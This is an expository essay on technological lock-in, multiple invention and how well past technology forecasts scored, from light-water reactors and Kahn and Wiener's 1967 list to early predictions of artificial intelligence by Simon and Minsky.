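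The economist Robin Cowan explained how light water reactors gained an early lead over other designs in a 1990 article, *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in*. The US Navy wanted a reactor for submarines, and Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme, favoured light water, partly because it made a compact reactor possible. The submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it gave the job to Rickover's organisation, which adapted a design for an aircraft carrier. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. By the time other designs were ready for the market, engineers had much more experience with light water.

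General Electric and Westinghouse then extended light water's lead. From 1963 they sold complete light-water plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, but the sales persuaded utilities that the technology was ready. France had started with gas-cooled graphite reactors but gave up this design in 1969, so it ordered light-water reactors after the oil embargo.

This history fits the increasing returns in Arthur's model, because building reactors taught engineers to build better ones and trained operators and regulators. It fits poorly with the model's assumption that many small adopters arrive at random. There were few buyers, and the Navy was a very large one with a good reason for its choice. The step that could have gone differently was adapting a submarine design for power stations, which don't need to be compact.

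America's uranium enrichment plants may have mattered as much as the Navy. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, and the United States had built large plants to produce it for atomic bombs. Britain, France and Canada chose designs that could run on natural uranium, which they could obtain without American help. American engineers might therefore have favoured light water even without submarines, though its lead over other designs would probably have been smaller.

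Cowan cited engineers and economists who considered light water inferior, but a fair comparison is difficult when one technology has received most of the development money. Canada's heavy-water reactors have supplied electricity for decades and can refuel without shutting down. Their record shows that another design was workable, but not that the world would have saved money by choosing it.

### Three degrees of path dependence

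The two cases raise different questions about whether lock-in is a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) distinguished three kinds of path dependence that other economists had often treated as one. The blog Monotonous Menagerie (2011) summarises them.

In first-degree path dependence, the outcome depends on the starting point, but no one is worse off. Arthur's island is an example, since driving on the left works as well as driving on the right. In second-degree path dependence, people regret the outcome and would find it expensive to change, but they did as well as they could with what they knew. An example would be a utility that bought a light-water reactor in 1965 and later learned that heavy water would have been cheaper. In third-degree path dependence, people could have known about a better option and had a practical way to reach it, but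 they didn't take it.

Only the third degree is a market failure that might justify government action. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that it rests on "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions". Arthur, for example, assumed that nobody owned the competing technologies, but an owner can pay people to adopt a promising technology early. When A first gets 21 ahead in the worked example, S adopters gain only 0.1 units by deserting B, so B's owner could keep each of them by paying slightly more than that. If the owner waits until A is 100 ahead, keeping each adopter takes a payment of 8 units. An owner who expects large profits from a superior technology therefore has a strong reason to act early.

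They illustrated their argument with video recorders. IIASA repeats the usual story that VHS defeated Betamax despite being technologically worse. But Sony had launched Betamax in 1975, a year before VHS appeared, and lost this lead. The first Betamax cassettes could record for only one hour, which was too short for most films, while the first VHS cassettes could record for two. If buyers cared more about recording time than picture quality, they may have chosen the better product for their purpose. In Arthur's model, a lead short of the threshold can also disappear by chance, but recording time is an obvious reason why Betamax lost its lead.

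But owners do not always rescue the best technology. General Electric and Westinghouse subsidised the design that was already ahead because they made it. Arthur found in the 1989 version that buyers' foresight can also make matters worse, because rational expectations about what others will choose can strengthen the tendency towards lock-in. People who expect the leading technology to win will join it sooner. If they switch when one technology leads by 6 adoptions instead of 21, a short run of luck decides the outcome, because the average wait for lock-in falls from 441 adoptions to 36.

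Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) later reported that claims of lock-in to inferior technologies had no empirical support in private markets, but added that less was known about nonmarket settings. The reactor case is largely a nonmarket one, because a navy and several governments made the important early choices without facing the competition that Liebowitz and Margolis expected to correct mistakes.

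David (2000), *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, begins its reply to the critics by defining path dependence as a property of contingent processes that cannot be reversed, with no claim about efficiency. This is a retreat from calling an outcome "the wrong system", but it is the right definition for judging forecasts. To predict what kind of reactor people would build, a forecaster in 1950 needed to know whether the choice was still open, and first-degree path dependence is enough to leave it open.

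Railway gauges, the distances between the rails, are better evidence than keyboards that small events can fix a technology's direction. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a gauge becomes more valuable to a railway when more connecting railways use it. Most of Europe adopted 1,435 millimetres, while Russia, Spain and Portugal chose wider gauges. Since different countries locked in to different gauges and all of them work, engineering alone cannot have determined the choice.

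### How often inventors duplicate one another

Multiple discovery is evidence about whether people would have had railways at all, rather than about design details such as the gauge. Using it this way requires knowing how common duplication is, and a list like Ogburn and Thomas's cannot show that because it leaves out inventions that nobody duplicated.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter took about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for duplicates of each. He found more than one attempt for 105 of them (55 percent). In 72 cases (38 percent), at least two attempts succeeded or nearly did. The rate varied little over time or between fields. Potter concluded that the ideas behind inventions are often fairly obvious once the necessary materials exist, and that important problems attract many people.

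Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several other studies that found much lower rates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent reported that somebody had beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, this implies a risk of about 2.5 percent per project. A study of structural biology found that separate teams had worked on closely related structures for 2.9 percent of proteins. In the US patent system, disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02 percent of successful applications.

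Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. Potter examined only famous inventions, which usually solved problems that many people cared about, and he included attempts separated by many years. The other studies also covered ordinary work and mostly looked for duplicate work done at about the same time. Clancy concluded that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important, but not for other ideas.

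Looser matching also produces more duplicates. Potter counted the transistor because Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar idea in 1926, although Lilienfeld probably never built a working one and could hardly have done so with the materials of the time. Potter also counted the steam turbine because Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons both made one in the early 1880s, but their turbines were different types. Potter acknowledges that such decisions are judgement calls. Michaël Bikard writes in INSEAD Knowledge that even in science, where researchers can compare published papers, some twins are "more identical than others".

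It is also hard to tell whether inventors worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, which makes it stronger and more elastic. But Hancock apparently began after examining a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Counting his work as independent would wrongly suggest that vulcanised rubber did not depend on Goodyear. Potter excluded this case, but he could not settle every such question.

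Even an accurate list has a large gap, because it cannot include things that nobody discovered. In *Little Science, Big Science*, Derek de Solla Price illustrated this by imagining 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. If an average of *m* hands reach for each apple, the chance that exactly *k* hands reach for a particular one is e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k*/*k*!. With *m* equal to 1, about 368 apples get no hands, 368 get one, 184 get two and 80 get more than two. The apples that get no hands, more than a third of the total, represent the discoveries that nobody made. Merton's collection contained 179 discoveries with two discoverers and 51 with three, close to the 184 and 61 that the formula predicts.

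The same formula can be applied to Potter's figures. Among apples that somebody picks, the proportion that more than one hand reaches for is (1 − e^(−*m*) − *m*e^(−*m*))/(1 − e^(−*m*)). This equals 38 percent when *m* is about 0.9, which leaves 41 percent of the apples unpicked. Frequent duplication is therefore compatible with many missed opportunities. The calculation does not estimate how many inventions the world lacks, because some ideas are easier to find than others, and an idea that everyone misses in one generation may turn up in the next.

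### Would other societies have found the same things?

Inventors who duplicate one another usually draw on the same knowledge. Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, and *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a list of 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs. All 25 could build on what Europeans and Americans had learned about electricity, so they are much weaker evidence that the light bulb was inevitable than 25 separate runs of history would be.

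In *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, the economic historian Mokyr (2001) asked whether other societies would eventually have made light bulbs if the West had never discovered electricity. He thought they would not, and that humanity without the West would probably never have had digital computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors either. He argued that lists of multiple inventions address the wrong question, which is whether the world would have had light bulbs without Edison.

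He divided the contingency of technology into three levels: whether people acquire the necessary knowledge of nature, whether they turn it into a working technique, and which technique they select if several are available. Duplicate inventions are mainly evidence about the second level, because the inventors already have the knowledge and nobody has yet chosen between their machines. Arthur's model concerns the third level, selection.

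Mokyr's strongest claim is difficult to test. He pointed to countries that had rejected or failed to absorb Western technology, but admitted that contact with the West had affected them too. The Americas before 1492 are a better test, since they had been isolated from Europe and Asia for thousands of years. People there independently developed farming, cities and writing, but they did not smelt iron. Some Mexican craftsmen put wheels on small clay figures, but nobody there is known to have used wheeled carts, perhaps because they had no oxen or horses to pull them. So some broad capabilities appeared on both sides of the Atlantic, while others that Europeans considered basic did not.

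Wars have produced shorter separations. Clancy describes research showing that during the First World War, the share of scientists' citations that went to papers from enemy countries fell by 85 percent. Judging by their papers' titles, the two sides worked on increasingly different subjects as the war continued. American and Soviet mathematicians also developed different specialities during the Cold War. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said that a Soviet colleague had helped him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. But it is far from clear that new access to Soviet mathematics greatly improved American mathematics as a whole, so each side may have found adequate substitutes for much of what it had missed.

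Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, takes a position between Mokyr and Merton. He argues that path dependence is probably strong, partly because inventors combine existing components and there are far too many combinations to try. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten components from 100. Inventors search these combinations haphazardly, and the options that get an early lead receive most of the later improvement.

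Clancy also gives reasons to expect limits on how much small events matter. Most combinations may be useless, so searches from different starting points would keep arriving at the same few good ones. The regularities of nature are the same everywhere, and people can discover them by several routes. Inventors, unlike evolution, can also look ahead and abandon an unpromising path. He therefore expects that a rerun of history would change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but thinks the major ones would tend to appear eventually. He bases this judgement on several kinds of evidence, none of which comes close to a rerun of modern industrial history.

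### One machine, several levels of contingency

The typewriter appears in both arguments. If Sholes was the fifty-second person to invent one, some kind of writing machine was almost inevitable. But that also weakens any claim that his keyboard was inevitable, since so many other inventors could have arranged the keys differently. Merton and David could therefore both be right about typewriters, because multiple discovery is evidence about whether a writing machine would be invented, while lock-in is evidence about which design would prevail.

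The use of an invention can also vary. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office with a similar device. Gray and his financial backer thought there was more money in sending several telegraph messages along one wire, so Gray put the telephone aside. The near tie is often cited as an example of inevitability. Without Bell, telephones would probably still have arrived before long, but telegraph companies might have controlled them and used them mainly to help their own operators. In Budapest, a company founded in 1893 used telephone lines for another purpose, reading the news and playing concerts to thousands of subscribers.

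A forecaster who predicts "electricity from nuclear fission" is thus more likely to be right than one who predicts light-water reactors, though both know less about how many countries will want them. The broader forecast is also less useful, because a utility cannot order a reactor without knowing the design. Even an inevitable invention may arrive after the year a forecaster named. Clancy's figures for scientific papers suggest that the chance of someone else publishing a neglected idea is 2 to 3 percent a year. At that rate, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. Important ideas attract more people and should reappear sooner, but a 20-year delay would still have taken up more than half of the time between the RAND study and 2000.

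## How the forecasts scored when they fell due

Most of the dated forecasts of the 1960s had fallen due by the end of 2000, but few people checked how many had come true. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), an article by a professional futurist, gives several reasons. Futurists often offer a forecast as one possibility among many, not as a claim about what will happen. Many forecasts belong to the clients who paid for them and stay private. Clients also decide whether to act on a forecast soon after they receive it, so nobody has much reason to check it thirty years later.

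Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy little, if at all, and expertise in the field being forecast made no difference. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

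### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The best-known count concerns the 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts from industry and universities to judge each one independently. Muehlhauser describes the scale they used:

1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that has materialised.
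2. "Okay": a good prediction that has materialised.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": what were they thinking?

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed. The rule is fairly strict. If five judges rated a forecast "Okay" and three rated it "Not Yet", the average would be 2.4 and the forecast would fail, although most judges thought it had come true.

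The four best-rated items were cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and a range of uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and a cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence.

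These failures had different causes. Nobody found a safe way to make people hibernate. The United States tested nuclear explosives for digging and for releasing natural gas, but gave up in the 1970s, partly because people objected to the radioactivity. In 1972 it also agreed with the Soviet Union to limit missile defences, though these were expensive and easy to overwhelm in any case. Politics therefore contributed to two of the four worst misses, but the score does not distinguish them from the failure of hibernation. This means a low score cannot show how often an outside event was to blame.

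Albright also sorted the items into nine fields. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 percent correct, and no other field reached much more than 50 percent. He attributed the difference to trends already visible in 1967. Electronics were becoming steadily more capable and were also getting cheaper, which let more people experiment with them, and their work kept the trends going.

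If Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 percent of the list to come true, as Muehlhauser thought, they were badly overconfident. Untrained people who say they are 90 percent sure of the answer to a general knowledge question are usually right 70 to 80 percent of the time. A common penalty for probability forecasts is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). With 45 percent of the items coming true, a forecast of 90 percent for every item would have an average penalty of 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9², or 0.45. A forecast of 50 percent for every item would have a lower penalty, 0.25.

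Muehlhauser had doubts about this reading, because it is hard to believe that anyone gave human hibernation a 90 percent chance. Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that 90 to 95 of the items each had a good chance, perhaps 65 to 90 percent. They would then have expected roughly 60 to 85 successes, still well above 45. It is also hard to say whether 45 was a poor result in itself, since nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same items. Some items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were so vague that the judges could hardly agree on them.

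### Why military forecasts scored higher

Kott and Perconti got a much better result in a later count, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They collected predictions about land warfare in 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They removed qualifications such as "if research succeeds" and left out statements too vague to judge, which left 81 predictions. Ten senior Army scientists then rated the predictions in their own fields from 0 to 1, giving partial credit to those that were half right. Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by giving more weight to the best-informed scientists.

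The average score was 0.76. As in Albright's study, information technology did best. The 38 statements about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Weapons that fire directly at a visible target did worst, at 0.50. But four of the nine statements in that group formed contradictory pairs. For example, one source said that an aircraft would carry an electromagnetic gun, and another said that no such guns would be available. At most one statement in each pair could be true, so the group could not have scored above 0.78.

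The high average depends heavily on what counted as success. A technology passed if anyone had finished and tested a working system, offered one for sale or put one into experimental use. Kott and Perconti ignored how widely armies had adopted it, because adoption depends on wars and politics, which they thought should be forecast separately. This is a sensible way to judge a research programme. But a forecast isn't marked wrong if governments chose a different weapon, so the study leaves out much of what an event that changes technology's direction would affect.

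Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who also required forecasts to get the date roughly right. The date could be off by up to 30 percent of the forecast's length, so an event predicted 20 years ahead had to happen between 14 and 26 years after the forecast. Only 14 percent of forecasts made 11 or more years ahead passed.

| Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
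|---|---|---|
| American predictions, 1890–1940 (Wise) | It had happened or was on the way | Under half |
| 100 innovations for 2000 (Albright) | The judges' average said it had materialised | About 45% |
| 81 military technologies for 2020 (Kott and Perconti) | A working system existed somewhere | 76% |
| Dated forecasts, 11 or more years ahead (Fye and colleagues) | It happened close to the predicted year | 14% |

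The definitions cannot explain the whole range, because the forecasts also differed. But the order of the last three is consistent with people being better at judging what is possible than when it will arrive.

No one seems to have published a full scoring of this kind for RAND's 1964 Delphi study. Bauman wrote that many of its predictions came true, with artificial organs and oral contraceptives as examples, but gave no count. A fair test would use the ranges as well as the medians. If the science panel had judged its own uncertainty well, about a quarter of the events would have come after the upper quartile of its answers. Gordon and Helmer reported an upper quartile of 2000 for fusion power, limited control of regional weather, and general immunisation against bacteria and viruses, and none of the three had arrived by then. If the panel had judged its uncertainty well and the events were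 independent, all three would come after the upper quartile less than 2 percent of the time (0.25³), although three conspicuous failures are a biased sample.

### Fine or poor? The dispute of 2022

Two people scored futurists in 2022 and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* to find out whether predictions about the distant future, including his own about artificial intelligence, deserved any attention. To avoid choosing people because they had been right, he picked the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and excluded their fiction.

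Arb Research, a small consultancy, searched 475 files that covered about a third of the three men's non-fiction and scored the predictions it found. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The last two columns show the share that was right if one leaves out the ambiguous cases and near misses, as Karnofsky did, and the share if one counts them all as wrong:

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving these out | Right, counting these as wrong |
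|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use the screen of a telephone to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky found Clarke's successes less striking and thought Heinlein's record looked bad. He concluded that the three were mediocre as a group but far from clueless.

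The harsher critic took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Most had made too few clear predictions to score. Among the rest, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right 7 percent of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. The critic blamed their habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially.

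The two samples contain different kinds of forecasters. Kurzweil built his reputation on bold claims about the next 10 or 20 years, while Asimov had no need to be bold in his essays and had more time to be proved right. Karnofsky's choice of whom to score may also be biased. In the comments on the copy of the article on the internet forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that science fiction becomes classic partly because its picture of the future ages well, and another pointed out that Asimov was already a well-known futurist.

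The critic also counted near misses as wrong. The last column of the table shows that this accounts for at most 9 percentage points, even if every ambiguous case was a near miss. A larger difference may be that the critic would have refused to score many of the predictions that Arb marked as right. These included predictions that something "may well" happen or that an existing trend would become more important.

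Both sides considered Kurzweil, so his case shows how much the scoring method can matter. In 2020 volunteers rated 105 of his predictions for 2019 on a scale from true to false. About 12 percent of all their ratings were "true". But the volunteers often disagreed, and when the ratings are first averaged for each prediction, only three of the 105 are closest to "true". Karnofsky found nearly three times as many false or weakly false ratings as true or weakly true ones, and still called Kurzweil's overall record somewhere between mediocre and fine.

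The comments on LessWrong show how hard the vague claims are to interpret. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong because it took him to mean travel for the masses. A reader objected that the first satellite flew eight years later, then found that the sentence came from a passage about old people retiring to the Moon, which supported Arb's interpretation. Heinlein also expected an electronic "brain" to control all aircraft across a continent. Arb had marked this right, apparently because of autopilots, but changed it to ambiguous when the reader complained.

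Heinlein's remark that interplanetary travel "is yours when you pay for it" is even harder to score. Arb treated it as a forecast of commercial trips. The same reader instead took it to mean that the technology would be ready if somebody provided the money, which would make it a conditional forecast, and arguably a correct one. Under the first reading Heinlein misjudged rockets, while under the second he made no prediction about what governments would do.

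Arb's difficulty ratings have a different problem, which is that the name of the top rating, "prescient", implies that the prediction came true. The rating was meant for predictions made with no trend to go on. If the scorers let the outcome influence the rating, difficult predictions would look more accurate than they were. This may be why Clarke did better on difficult predictions (58 percent) than on his predictions overall.

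Neither scoring shows how good futurists are in general. Karnofsky has good evidence that some people made detailed predictions that came true decades later, and the critic has good evidence that fame as a futurist is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

### What a score leaves out

All these counts start from a list of predictions, so they don't include developments that the list omitted. They measure the share of forecasts that came true. A planner also needs to know the share of important developments that somebody forecast, which can be very different. Suppose each of the 45 successes on Kahn and Wiener's list matched one important new technology. Albright's score would be 45 however many such technologies appeared by 2000, but the list would have covered 75 percent of them if there were 60 and 30 percent if there were 150.

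Kott and Perconti called this a profound limitation of their study. They considered failing to forecast a technology as serious as forecasting one that never appears, because an enemy might have the missed technology. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay *Futurism's Track Record* went further and thought it worse to miss home computers, the Web or antibiotics altogether than to predict too much of something.

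A reverse test would start with the technologies that mattered most in 2000 and look for them in the forecasts. Someone who had not read the forecasts would list those technologies, using an outside measure such as how much people spent on them or how many hours a day they used them. The testers would decide how close a match they required before checking the forecasts for each item.

They would also have to report how many forecasts they had searched. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's essay noted that Murray Leinster's story "A Logic Named Joe" had described networked home computers in 1946. Somebody replied that pulp magazines printed so many stories that one could find a plausible match for almost any invention. A planner in 1946 had no way to know which story to believe. The test is most informative for short lists like Kahn and Wiener's, where the forecasters had to choose what to include.

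In his 1996 essay *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg discusses many innovations he considered important. He listed them for another purpose, but they allow a small test of the forecasts. Those that spread after 1967 include fibre-optic cables, fax machines, mobile phones and personal computers. Kahn and Wiener did quite well on these. Their item on worldwide communication mentions "light pipes", and Kay found facsimile machines and pocket pagers, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones", in a version of their list.

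Personal computers are a less clear case. Kay thought Kahn and Wiener had missed them by expecting people to use terminals connected to a huge central machine. But the book's list includes home computers that would run the household and communicate with the outside world. A generous tester would accept this, though a stricter one would ask whether it describes a machine that its owner could use for anything. The 1964 RAND lists fail either way because they contain no privately owned computer.

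This is an easy test because it covers only four technologies, all from the field where Kahn and Wiener were strongest. A proper test would have to cover medicine, energy and every other field. Still, the result suggests that forecasters were better at predicting the machines than at predicting what people would do with them.

### Why an invention's uses stay unclear

Arb's figures show the same difficulty. Arb separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or with culture. Subtracting the first group from each writer's total gives the second:

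| | Right about what technology could do | Right about its economic or cultural side |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 | 12 of 37 |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 | 44 of 110 |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 | 5 of 26 |
| Together | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers did worse on economic and cultural predictions. If the predictions were independent, a gap this large would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The gap also agrees with Wise's finding about earlier American forecasts.

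Rosenberg tried to explain why this is so hard. He argued that new uncertainties begin once an invention works, and often last for decades, although people usually think the main uncertainty is whether it will work. Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, expected shipping lines, navies and newspapers to use it for private messages where nobody could lay a wire. One future leader of the broadcasting industry could think of only one regular use for public broadcasts, Sunday sermons, because that was the only time one man regularly addressed a mass audience.

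Forecasts miss these events partly because most inventions start out primitive. In the late 1940s Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, saw no large market for computers. The ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, filled a room more than 100 feet long and needed 18,000 vacuum tubes to work at the same time. Rosenberg thought Watson was probably right about the market for a machine like that. But Watson failed to foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become.

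A forecaster who extended the right curves might have avoided Watson's mistake. Extending curves helps less when one invention's value depends on another. Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first refused to patent the laser because light had never mattered to telephones. They would have been right without optical fibre, which in the early 1960s was too crude to carry calls. The best transatlantic cable in 1966 could carry 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, could carry 40,000. A list of separate inventions can easily miss such combinations, because 100 inventions can form 4,950 pairs.

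People also tend to see a new technology as an aid to the old one. In the 1830s and 1840s, they thought of railways as feeders for canals. Some inventors build a machine for one narrow job and only later discover its other uses, as with the steam engine, which began as a pump for flooded mines. Even Howard Aiken, a pioneer of computing, wrote in 1956 that it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine designed to solve differential equations was also suited to preparing a department store's bills.

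Finally, somebody has to recognise what people might want. Marconi understood radio waves, but David Sarnoff, an immigrant with little education who later led the company RCA, saw that radio could bring music and news into every home. The Concorde airliner flew very well, but it cost British and French taxpayers several billion dollars because too few people would pay to fly on it.

Rosenberg preferred to call the forecaster's position "ignorance", because nobody had even rough probabilities for the laser's future uses. This is a stronger claim than a Delphi panel's doubt about dates, which the panel could express as a range.

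Rosenberg described his evidence as anecdotal. He chose innovations that became enormously important, which favours cases where early users thought too small, and he gives fewer examples of inventions whose first and obvious use turned out to be the main one. He also explains why forecasters missed so many uses without showing that events could have led people to use the same inventions differently. Perhaps nobody in 1900 foresaw broadcasting, but many amateurs owned radios by 1920, and several countries began regular broadcasts within a few years of each other. Without Sarnoff, somebody else would almost certainly have tried it.

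### Kay's challenge: the error was mainly pace

Kay thought Kahn and Wiener had based their 1967 list on the pace of earlier decades, and that technological change outside electronics had since slowed. In 1939 people normally crossed the Atlantic by liner. Thirty years later a jet made the journey in about six hours, and thirty years after that it still took about six hours, though the seats were more comfortable. Kahn and Wiener had expected giant supersonic airliners, personal flying platforms, programmed dreams, drugs to improve memory and new ways to generate power, but in 1998 most electricity still came from burning fossil fuels.

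If Kay is right, many of the misses can be explained without a turning point. The forecasters were too optimistic about some industries and not optimistic enough about electronics, and both are errors about the pace of progress. Albright's results by field fit this account well, and so do Kott and Perconti's.

Supersonic airliners are a good test of Kay's explanation because political decisions also affected them. Congress stopped funding an American one in 1971, and the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land two years later. Different decisions might have put more of these aircraft into service, but they would still have burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and oil became much more expensive soon afterwards. Cost would probably have kept most travellers on slower aircraft anyway, so Kay's explanation is at least as good as one that relies on the vote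 in Congress.

His challenge also blurs the line between pace and nature. Suppose, with invented figures, that one industry improves by 20 percent a year and another by 2 percent. After 33 years the first is about 410 times better and the second about twice as good. People will solve many of their problems with the first industry's products, even if they once expected to use the second's. They may send a document by computer instead of flying to a meeting. A forecaster who knew both rates could have predicted some of this change in direction without foreseeing any event. Kahn and Wiener did not know the rates, but better measurement might have helped them more than a theory of contingency.

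### Branwen's challenge: right about what, wrong about when

Gwern Branwen objects even more directly in *Timing Technology*, arguing that visionaries are often right about what will happen and wrong about when. His main example is *The Media Lab*, Stewart Brand's 1988 book about a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Branwen found that the lab's researchers had described much of ordinary life in the following decades, including broadband and pocket-sized computers. Yet hardly any of them became rich from these ideas, because they started a few years too early or too late.

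Some forecasts named the right technology but expected it too early. General Magic, founded around 1990, planned a networked world of small touchscreen devices, but the largest rewards went to Apple and Google, which entered the business much later. The investor Eric Jackson expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was disappointed year after year until they suddenly did. Pets.com's investors were right that Americans would buy dog food online, but the company collapsed after the internet boom of the 1990s. People had the idea of virtual reality in the 1950s, long before computers could produce it convincingly.

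If this is typical, the old futurists were right to worry most about the pace of change, because they already had a good idea of what was coming.

It is probably not typical. The researchers of 1988 were building early versions of the things they described, and many of these reached the public within 20 years, so they had less to foresee than someone in 1964 thinking about 2000. Branwen also looks back from technologies that succeeded, which makes it easy to find people who were early. Nobody can yet tell whether the hibernation enthusiasts were early or wrong. He uses this kind of bias to explain why people forget failed companies, but it applies to failed visions too.

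Whether the videophone forecast was right depends on how it is described. Critics of futurism used to cite the videophone as something people did not want, and Lucky had said much the same of Bell's Picturephone. In 2012 Branwen watched his aunt make a video call to her daughter on an iPhone and concluded that the earlier equipment had not been good enough. The forecast "People will see each other when they call" was correct except for its date. But Bell had planned a separate device, and people adopted video calling as an extra function of a computer they already carried, so a company that built the Picturephone in 1971 and waited would still have had the wrong product.

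Even the timing of a technology can depend on small events. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus, said that somebody could have built his headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007, but nobody was paying attention. By his account, the technology was ready years before anyone used it, so extrapolating computing power would not have predicted the date. He had an interest in making his own contribution look important, though the delay he describes was only a few years.

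After tracking down many old predictions, Muehlhauser came away with an impression between Branwen's view and its opposite. In *Futurism's Track Record*, he wrote that futurists judged what would be technically feasible far better than most educated people did. They were often too optimistic about dates, and they showed little ability to predict long-term social effects or which working inventions would become popular products. Branwen's cases mostly support the point about feasibility, since a pocket computer and a virtual-reality headset are both things that engineers might build.

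Branwen advises research funders to support many different projects and keep returning to ideas that failed before, in case conditions have improved, instead of trying to pick the right moment. This would have worked well for videophones and online pet shops, but funders can return only to ideas that someone has already had.

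## 1957 to 2022: forecasts of artificial intelligence and the arrival of deep learning

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a well-known case of researchers returning to an idea that had failed. Around 1970 most researchers gave up on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, but since 2012 nearly all the leading AI systems have been neural networks. The first AI forecasters expected people to build thinking machines within a few decades, but by a different method.

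Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist, made the most famous early forecast of artificial intelligence at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell of RAND, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their claim that machines already existed "that think, that learn, and that create". They predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

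The chess forecast was right except for its date. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Simon and Newell were also wrong about the method. They hoped to give computers heuristics, the rules of thumb that people use on problems with no set procedure, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes an account of early researchers who thought that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips, and it could not have handled problems of the kind Simon and Newell had in mind.

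A simpler forecast of the same event did much better. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to Kasparov's level. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) credits them with getting the year right. They didn't need a theory of how the program would play, but they couldn't use the curve to predict what else the program could do.

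Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to a 1965 book, but Muehlhauser traced it to 1960. Simon's timing was badly wrong, but he was more accurate about which work would remain for people. In the same passage, he expected them to keep their greatest advantage in rough physical surroundings, face-to-face services and some kinds of unusual problem.

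Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". He too was wrong about the date, and he underrated the method that later succeeded. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not do certain things, and funding for neural networks soon dwindled. Life magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust the article, which claimed that a robot could explore the Moon when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

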